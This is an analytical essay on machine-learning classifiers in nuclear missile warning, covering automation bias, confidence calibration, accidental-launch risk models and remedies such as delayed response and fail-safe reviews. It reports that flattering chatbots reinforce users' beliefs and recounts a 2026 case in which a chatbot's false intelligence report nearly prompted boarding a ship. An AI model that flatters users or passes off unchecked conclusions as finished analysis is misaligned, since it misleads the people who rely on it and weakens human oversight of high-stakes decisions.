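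In the story, he can no longer access the raw data because of new machine learning tools. When the system warns of an incoming missile, he wonders whether someone has hacked it or whether the algorithm learned from biased data, but he has no way to test either idea. He can report the warning or hold it back on a hunch, and he comes to doubt that he is in a position to question the machine.

The sergeant's problem comes from a decision about the display, not from machine learning. Designers could show a learned classifier's output beside the plume's brightness and path, or they could hide the raw data behind a fixed threshold. But raw data help only if someone has time to read them. At five seconds each, 32 measurements would take two minutes and 40 seconds, so designers would have to choose a few to show. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried more about AI outputs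 that support a rapid decision and that nobody can check than about outputs that people can check without time pressure. Good displays let a warning crew check some of the data, but the crew is still under time pressure.

### What caught the past alarms

Officers have recognised false alarms without understanding the software. In November 1979 and June 1980 they did so by checking the sensors, before engineers had found a likely cause, and nobody has fully explained either failure. Data that had not passed through the faulty part helped the officers most. A learned classifier could prevent this check if it replaces the data on the screen, or if it combines several sensors into one result without showing the sources.

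Petrov is a partial exception, because he knew his system well enough to distrust it. But he knew that it had been rushed into service, and a crew can learn similar facts about an opaque program if its developers publish honest test results.

Opacity matters more after a false alarm, when engineers have to prevent the next one. After the false alarms of June 1980, they could redesign NORAD's messages because they understood the format, even though some doubt remained about the chip. The cause of a neural network's mistake may be spread over thousands of adjustable numbers, with no single part to replace. Engineers can retrain the network on the event it misclassified, but retraining also changes how it classifies other events, so they have to test the whole program again. Until they finish, crews cannot tell whether the next warning comes from the same fault.

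### Whether explanations help

DIU's 2026 request for AI software requires products to show their reasoning, which could help people catch errors, but experiments on other tasks suggest that explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

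In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people who used a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Explanations did reduce blind agreement when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than solving the maze unaided. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and accept the answer when checking takes too much effort.

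A list of 32 weighted measurements would probably be hard for a warning crew to check. A short film of the bright spot over the last minute, shown beside the drift speed of nearby clouds, would be easy to check and would let the crew reject the verdict for a reason unrelated to how the program works. Nobody seems to have published a test of either display with missile warning crews. Anyone can confirm the solution to a maze by tracing it with a finger, but an infrared track has no answer that can be confirmed so easily.

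### What a confidence score is worth

A confidence score is faster to read than an explanation, but it is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the tracks rated at 90 percent turn out to be real. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern image recognition networks were often badly overconfident, while an older and less accurate network was not. One modern network overstated its accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average. Dividing its scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities reduced the gap to about one point. For example, with two possible labels, a score difference of 4 means 98 percent confidence. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers the confidence to 88 percent without changing which label the network chooses.

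They chose that number using images of the same kind as those in the test. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, then tested several ways of estimating confidence on data that became steadily less like the training data, such as increasingly blurred images. Calibration got worse as the images changed, even with the correction that had worked on familiar images. A new missile or an unusual glint would also be unlike the training data, so a score is likely to be least reliable on the tracks where the crew needs it most.

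Checking whether a program's highest scores are calibrated takes a long time because real launches are rare. Suppose a program rates 65 tracks a year at 99 percent, but only 95 percent of such tracks are real. In about one year out of six, it would make at most one mistake among the 65, as people would expect if its scores were correct. Engineers could need several years to notice that its errors at this level were five times as common as its scores implied.

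### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured it with students in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were always accurate.

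A warning crew could make both mistakes, by overlooking a missile that the software has rejected or by passing on a false track that it has accepted. The students were not professionals, and nothing was at stake if they crashed, so the percentages do not carry over to warning crews. But the students who followed the aid had raw data on their screens and did not act on it, which weakens the case that raw data alone would protect a crew.

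Falcone and colleagues give two reasons to expect the bias in missile warning. Operators overestimate a system more when they are further from the original data. An operator who reads radar returns judges whether a missile is there, while one who reads an algorithm's output may be told only whether an attack is in progress. The system is also right almost all the time, because attacks almost never happen. Software that always reported "no attack" would have been right about nuclear attacks every day since missile warning began, so a long record of correct answers is no evidence that a program can recognise an attack.

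People do not always defer to machines, though. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified objects in a national security scenario, with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also affected how people used the advice.

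If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make a crew trust it too much, and only deeper training would correct that. This is an inference, because the experiment compared different people and did not retest anyone after a course. The participants were also members of the public, whereas warning crews work under orders and drill the same procedure for months. Falcone and colleagues think military training and trust in the organisation make the bias worse.

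*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public, and its design would suit a test of warning crews. Participants first practise on five aircraft images, without time pressure and with immediate feedback, which gives a baseline for each person. They then identify aircraft in ten scenarios. After each initial answer, most participants receive a recommendation and can keep or change their answer. The recommendation may be right or wrong, come from a human analyst or an AI, and have high or low confidence, which makes eight combinations. A ninth group receives no advice. Because people answer before they see the advice, the researchers can count how often a wrong recommendation replaces a right answer, and whether a low-confidence label prevents this.

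A better classifier helps less if crews become less vigilant. Suppose a crew passes on one false track in 1,000, and software then removes 80 percent of the false tracks at random. If the crew trusted the remaining tracks more and passed on one false track in 200, it would report as many false alerts to its superiors as before. A real filter would mostly remove the easy cases, so a much smaller loss of vigilance could cancel the gain.

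Chatbots may cause a stronger form of the bias. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people who use large language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". The finding fits a tool that summarises warnings better than a classifier that labels tracks, because the classifier does not write persuasive text.

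### A false intelligence report in 2026

In a recent case from intelligence analysis, not missile warning, people acted on a machine's mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a document that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The document stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

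According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which retells CNN's account, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and officials treated it like any other and prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called the operation off. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. It is not clear what prompted the closer look.

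This account comes entirely from people CNN did not name. According to Gulf News' *False AI intel on nuclear cargo pushed US to brink of clash*, four said that the military moved towards an operation, two that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others that aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war", but Perfil cautions that the public evidence cannot show whether boarding the ship would have led to fighting. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the incident as a real path to nuclear catastrophe,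 but he relies on CNN for what happened.

If the account is right, the second use of AI did as much harm as the first, because a reader might have been suspicious of a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the finished report looked like ordinary work. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The error is weak evidence of how often a missile classifier would be wrong, since interpreting a manifest is a much looser task than sorting infrared tracks. It is better evidence of how well people catch AI mistakes. They found this one only after aircraft had reportedly taken off, even though they had time to go back to the source, whereas a missile warning crew has about three minutes.

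### Frequent alarms and rare ones

Supporters of better classifiers answer some of this well by pointing out that the many false tracks crews see now also harm attention. If the Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential events a month counts what people review, and each review takes two minutes, reviews fill about 18 minutes of every hour. Removing 80 percent of the events would cut that to under four minutes, and the crew could use the time saved to examine doubtful tracks more closely.

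People who hear many false alarms also start to ignore alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, told volunteers that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms would be true. About nine in ten volunteers responded to roughly that share of the alarms, so those who expected few true alarms ignored most alarms. Professionals may do better. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied 495 alerts warning American controllers that aircraft were too close together. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or reacted more slowly.

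People also tend to miss very rare targets. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The participants missed a far larger share of the tools when few images contained one. Part of this may be sensible caution about reporting a target. In the worked example, an observer trying to make as few errors as possible should demand stronger evidence when launches are rarer, and will therefore miss a larger share of them even with the same skill.

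| Share of cases with a real target | Targets missed in the experiment | Launches missed by the ideal observer in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | 16 percent | 7 percent |
| 1 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent |

A filter on false tracks would have the opposite effect on crews. With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, real launches are far rarer than anything in the experiment. If the filter removes 80 percent of the false tracks, a real launch goes from one track in 1,201 to one in 241. Crews should then be somewhat quicker to believe a track, and so miss fewer launches but pass on more false tracks. They would still see nearly two false tracks an hour, so they would stay in practice.

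Loss of practice becomes a greater danger if software gets so good that a false track appears only once a month. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that people who depend on machines lose skills and the habit of critical thought, and could panic if the system failed. Defense One quotes a warning that AI tools may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting images of weapons into some of the scans they inspect. A warning centre could insert artificial tracks in the same way, but simulated attack data on live screens caused the alarm of November 1979. Drills on a separate copy of the system would be safer, though crews would know they were drills.

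### A machine that argues for restraint

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposes using AI to support the human check on an alert. An algorithm would look for evidence that the alert is false, using more than the technical data, and present it to people who are under great pressure to believe the alert. Sankaran expects AI to bring only small improvements in the speed and quality of the warning system itself, which is already highly automated. He is more concerned with decision-makers' fear of starting a war by mistake, and cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the system reduces the decision-maker's role to endorsing what the sensors report.

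Such an adviser could check things that crews have no time to look up, such as the angle of the Sun, exercises in progress and notices of research rockets. Suppose it finds a convincing harmless explanation for 80 percent of false alerts, and wrongly finds one for 5 percent of real attacks. Finding an explanation then divides the odds of an attack by 16. If the odds were even before, the chance of an attack falls to 6 percent. If the adviser finds no explanation, however, the chance rises to 83 percent. An adviser built to encourage restraint would therefore sometimes strengthen the case for launching, including for the one false alert in five that it could not explain.

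The adviser is useful only if it fails to find harmless explanations for real attacks. If it could produce a plausible one for every alert, it would provide no information, and a fluent chatbot might come close to that. Defense One also reports a Princeton finding that chatbots which flatter their users give them false confidence and reinforce what they already believe. Such a chatbot might agree with a commander who was convinced that an attack was under way instead of objecting. An enemy who knew which explanations the adviser accepted could launch during a glint or a scheduled exercise.

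Sankaran suggests training the algorithm on past false alerts. But there has been no real nuclear attack to compare them with, so a program trained only on those alerts could do well by calling every alert false. Hand-written checks, such as comparing the display with the sensors or calculating the Sun's position, are more realistic.

His other example is Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended against raising readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983, when parts of the Soviet forces had gone on unusual alert. An official review called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" and credited his instinct instead of his information. Perroots was judging an adversary's real behaviour, not a sensor's mistake. More data on the Soviet alert might have led him to raise readiness in response. He would have needed to know the reason for the alert, which may have been that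 some in Moscow feared the exercise was cover for an attack. A program that analyses plumes and radar echoes cannot supply that reason.

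## Fewer false alarms and the risk of a mistaken launch

The fifth premise is that fewer false alarms make a mistaken launch less likely. If leaders always reacted to a false alarm in the same way, this would be simple arithmetic. But people find it harder to dismiss an alarm from a system that is seldom wrong, so leaders may become more willing to launch on the false alarms that remain. For small risks,

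yearly risk of a mistaken launch = false alarms that reach leaders per year × chance that leaders launch on one.

Better software can reduce the number of false alarms. This could raise the chance of a mistaken launch if leaders trust the remaining alarms more, or lower it if they have more time to check each one.

### Which false alarms count

This formula counts only alarms that reach leaders, whereas the 80 percent cut reported for Northrop's program applies to false tracks on the crews' screens. American conferences from 1977 to 1983 suggest that a year with more alarms at the lower levels doesn't necessarily have more at the higher ones. According to Barrett and colleagues, officers held two higher-level threat assessment conferences in each of three of those years and none in the other four. One of the three was 1979, when officers also held 78 lower-level conferences to evaluate possible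 threats. Four years had more lower-level conferences than 1979, and at least two of those had no threat assessment conference. Seven years is a short record, but the lack of a clear link makes sense, since faults in data handling caused half of the threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980.

The highest level is the Missile Attack Conference, at which the president decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of no false alarm that had led to one in the United States. They knew of one false alarm worldwide that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Russian alarm of 1995. Better classifiers would therefore reduce a number that is already close to zero in the public record. The true number may be higher, because NORAD stopped publishing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s.

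### How trust can cancel the gain

Suppose that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 each year, that the warning system never misses an attack, and that leaders receive one false alarm a year. In 10,000 years they would receive about 10,000 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 0.01 percent. If better software cuts false alarms to one a century, leaders would receive about 100 false alarms and one real one in the same period. An alarm would then be about 100 times more likely to be real, but the chance would still be only about 1 percent.

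The risk of a mistaken launch falls only if the chance of launching on any given false alarm rises by less than a factor of 100. The table shows the point at which greater trust in the warnings cancels the gain.

| Chance of launching on a false alarm, at one a year | Yearly risk | Chance that gives the same risk at one a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 10 percent |
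| 1 percent | 1 in 100 | 100 percent |

If leaders would already launch on more than 1 percent of the false alarms that reach them, more trust in the warnings could not cancel a hundredfold cut in those alarms, because the chance of launching on each one could not rise a hundredfold. An 80 percent cut would be easier to cancel, since a fivefold rise in that chance would be enough.

If leaders became more willing to launch in proportion to the alarm's credibility, the risk of a mistaken launch would barely change. In the example, credibility rises 99-fold while the number of false alarms falls 100-fold, so the risk falls by only 1 percent.

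Real leaders would probably not respond so smoothly. A president who would launch only if an attack were more likely than not should refuse in both cases, because 1 percent is still far too low. The same president might decide differently in a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack during a tense month is 1 percent. With one false alarm a year, an alarm in that month has an 11 percent chance of being real, and the president waits. With one a century, the chance is 92 percent, and the president launches. The risk of a mistaken launch in that month therefore rises from zero to about 1 in 1,200. The president's rule is not foolish, since most alarms in such months would be real, but whether it is better than waiting depends on what the country would lose by waiting.

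American procedures once used a cruder version of this reasoning. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a false alarm from one type of sensor could be enough to produce that assessment.

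*If It's Broke, Don't Fix It* applies the argument about trust to the United States, warning that high confidence in the American system could make a malfunction extremely dangerous because operators would be unlikely to question its data. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* makes the same case against helping Russia repair its warning system. It argues that upgrades would add new parts to an already complex system and increase confidence in it. It also argues that a gradual decline that Russian officers understand is much less dangerous than a sudden loss.

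The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Petrov's distrust of a new and unfinished system helped him reject the 1983 alarm, but American officers with a better system also doubted the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 within minutes. Good sensors can also calm leaders, as Russian satellites probably did in 1995. Greater confidence may help prevent a mistaken launch if people trust sensors that show no attack, but make one more likely if they trust a program's verdict that an attack has begun. Automation bias would lead people to trust that verdict more than the program's record justifies.

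### Models of accidental nuclear war

In 1986, Wallace and colleagues modelled the steps from a warning to a launch and concluded that in a major crisis there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless a country adopted launch on warning. NORAD's data implied that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. This figure is not the chance of a war, since the study did not estimate how often crises happen, as Barrett and colleagues point out. They describe the study's alarms as ones that would put a leader under great pressure to launch.

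Linn Sennott, a mathematician who co-wrote that study, also analysed overlapping false alarms, in work cited by *Let's go No-LOW*. Two unrelated alarms can seem to confirm each other if the second arrives before officers have resolved the first. If alarms arrive randomly at a rate of λ a year and each takes a fraction τ of a year to resolve, about λ²τ overlaps occur a year. With 150 alarms a year, near the middle of the American range, and an average of three and a half minutes to resolve each one, an overlap would occur about once every seven years.

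Because the rate is squared, halving the number of alarms cuts overlaps to a quarter, and an 80 percent cut reduces them to a twenty-fifth. This is a good argument for the fifth premise, and it applies even to alarms well below the leaders' level. The formula assumes that alarms are independent. If a storm or a software fault produced several at once, overlaps would be more common, and a filter that removed only isolated alarms would do little to prevent them.

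The most detailed public model, which Barrett and colleagues published in 2013, is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In the model, mistaken signs of attack arrive at random, officers pass some of them to leaders for a decision, and leaders launch in response to some of those. The model distinguishes calm periods from crises, when one unresolved alarm from a single type of sensor can be enough to reach leaders. It also includes a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for a strike by the other, but this adds very little risk.

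In one model, the estimated yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch on a false alarm is 2 percent on average, with a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 percent. About half the risk therefore comes from crises, although the model's assumptions imply only about 14 hours of crisis a year on average.

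The weakest estimate in the model is the chance that leaders launch on a false alarm. Nobody has ever done so, so Barrett and colleagues used a statistical rule for events with no recorded occurrence. The rule starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n opportunities without the event, it gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). With one known case, the Russian alarm of 1995, this gives a one in three chance of a launch on the next such alarm. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better at producing a range than a best estimate.

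Lowering the assumed rate of false alarms reduced the risk by a smaller proportion, which seems to support the argument about trust. The same rule explains this result. With fewer past alarms, there are fewer cases in which officers declined to raise one to the top level, so the rule gives each new alarm a higher chance of being raised. In a rough calculation for one country, the average rate would produce about 32 threat assessment conferences in 37 years, and the rule would give each new one a 3 percent chance of going to the top level. With 80 percent fewer conferences, that chance would be 12 percent, and the number of top-level alarms would fall by only about a fifth.

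Barrett and colleagues' result reflects the analysts' knowledge, not how officers behave. The calculation assumed that the false alarm rate had been lower all along. If a country instead reduced its false alarms from now on, the 32 past cases would still count as evidence, and the model's top-level alarms would fall in proportion. The result therefore does not show that better warning makes leaders more trusting, and no published model seems to have included that effect with supporting data.

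They checked their estimate against a 37-year record without a mistaken launch. At the usual level of confidence, that record rules out a yearly risk above about 8 percent. Their estimate is consistent with that limit, but so are much lower ones. Their alarm data were three decades old, and they assumed that Russian systems and procedures worked roughly like American ones. They thought their figure for the chance of a crisis was probably too high.

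Later estimates cover nuclear war from all causes. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the risk at around 1 percent a year. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimates a chance above 50 percent over 66 years from crises, accidents and conventional wars combined, also at least 1 percent a year. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis figures from Hellman's earlier work, and their median for launches on false alarms is about as large as his figure for all causes. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that published estimates differ widely and considers the validity of all of them questionable, because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis.

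The models are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how much a better classifier would help. Barrett and colleagues, for instance, put all ordinary false alarms in one category, whatever caused them.

### What states might do with better warning

A state could use faster, more accurate warning to check alarms more carefully, or to launch sooner and on less evidence. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, Russian leaders facing an ICBM attack would have about 11 minutes to decide if they waited for both satellites and radars, and about 16 if they acted on one type of sensor. If alarms take three and a half minutes to resolve on average, with times distributed as in the model, about 4 percent would still be unresolved after 11 minutes and 1 percent after 16.

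Five extra minutes are therefore very valuable. But a state that gains them by dropping the second sensor loses its best protection against false alarms. Software that saved five minutes while keeping the second sensor would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, as supporters say, as long as leaders used the time to wait.

The Chinese evidence suggests that Beijing values speed. Richter and Tom cite a 2015 government white paper that gave priority to early warning and rapid response, and the 2020 military textbook, which describes high alert for land-based missiles as a prerequisite for the later development of nuclear weapons. If China relies on better software in place of a second check, as they think likely, the software would lower the risk by less than it would if China kept the check.

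However, the evidence does not show that better sensors caused this preference. China's leaders worried about losing their small arsenal in a first strike long before they had warning satellites. Richter and Tom also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation, and note that Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in 2024. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, argued the same year that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

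According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, when it feared that Soviet missiles could destroy its silos, and kept it after the Cold War. It has improved its sensors since then without giving up the option. This is weak evidence that better warning makes a posture more dangerous, but it suggests that better warning alone does not lead a government to relax its posture.

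An article from the Arms Control Association, an American group that works to reduce nuclear weapons, argues that Strategic Command gives priority to hitting every assigned target over avoiding a mistaken launch. Podvig suggests that the American posture may be a bigger problem than the Russian one.

American officials have denied having a launch-on-warning posture. Bob Bell, a White House official, said in 1999 that the United States had no such strategy and had never had one, according to a commentary in Warrior Maven, a defence news outlet. The dispute is partly about words. *Let's go No-LOW* treats "launch under attack" as exactly equivalent to "launch on warning", but notes that Russian experts commonly take the former term to mean retaliation after nuclear explosions.

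Some governments may also want the chance of a launch to stay high. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that launch-on-warning policies and automated launch systems "tie" a leader's hands, which can make a threat more believable. They asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones, and there was some evidence, inconsistent across the samples, that threats backed by automation were more credible still. One can infer, though the study did not test it, that a government that accepts this argument would be more comfortable automating a launch if its warning system seldom erred. The experiments measured how people reacted to threats, not how nuclear states respond to better sensors.

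### Delaying the response

If trust in the warnings can cancel the benefit of fewer false alarms, governments can try to reduce the risk of a mistaken launch directly. Falcone and colleagues support "decide under attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike by some or all of the nuclear forces. The president would cancel the strike if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the president died or communications failed. The president could then wait for proof without fearing that the delay would make retaliation impossible.

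The main danger is an order that nobody can cancel. Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy could create a convincing false signal on several systems, provoke the order and then cut communications. They reply that the delay leaves time to cancel it through other channels, which should still work because no warheads have landed.

Whether the proposal lowers the risk depends on how much more readily presidents would order a delayed strike than an immediate one. Suppose a president would launch immediately after 1 percent of false alarms, but would order a delayed strike after half of them because it seems safe. Cancellation would then have to succeed at least 98 percent of the time to keep the risk from rising. Ordinary communications would probably do better than that, but nobody can say how they would perform under deliberate attack.

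Another objection is that missiles in silos might be destroyed during the wait. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a first strike. Submarines at sea would also survive. Russia and China have less reason to be confident that their own forces would survive, so the same policy would be riskier for them.

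War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* questions the value of being able to launch early. It argues that the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so the option makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. The argument is strong if the president and the command network survive the first explosions. If they might not, an early launch also guards against a strike on the leadership, a risk that a delayed launch order with automatic execution is meant to address.

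The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) proposes to avoid the problem of cancellation by removing rapid-launch options from American plans and taking land-based missiles off high alert, whether or not Russia does the same. The missiles would stay off high alert even in a crisis, when the temptation to launch on a false alarm is greatest. Opponents worry that an enemy could exploit forces it knows to be off alert. Podvig partly agrees, and argues that verification prevents such measures from working. He suggests instead that each side lower its alert level secretly and only part of the time, so that an attacker could never know when the other side's forces were off alert.

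Barrett and colleagues modelled lowering alert levels half the time. They also modelled keeping missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as ICBMs.

| Measure | Median yearly risk in the model |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 percent |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7 percent |
| Both countries do so | 0.5 percent |
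| One country keeps its submarines far away | 0.5 percent |
| Both countries do so | 0.3 percent |

The differences are more informative than the levels because the levels depend heavily on the one in three guess. None of these measures requires better sensors, but each has a weakness. If one side learned to detect the other's periods of low alert, it might be tempted to strike during one. A promise to keep submarines away is hard to verify, and an enemy that relied on it would be more vulnerable to a surprise attack from close range.

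### Fail-safe reviews

A government could also search its whole nuclear system for faults and for procedures that lead people to act on them. Isabelle Williams's September 2026 Nuclear Threat Initiative article, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also says a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person depends on AI assessments or has too little time to question them.

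Hellman's example of the Concorde shows how a review can help without estimating the total risk. The aircraft had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. Before then, its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had pierced a tank. Reviewers could have seen the danger by tracing the chain of events that a tyre failure might start. Reviewers of a warning system could likewise trace a false track from the sensor to the president and record which checks it passed, including any that a new program had weakened.

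Such a review could lower the number of alarms that reach leaders and the chance that they launch in response to one. But it produces only recommendations, and a government that values a fast response may reject the ones that slow it down. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a review was thorough or whether anyone acted on it. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Williams writes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A periodic review can go out of date as soon as engineers retrain a classifier, so reviewers would have to repeat at least part of it after every major update.
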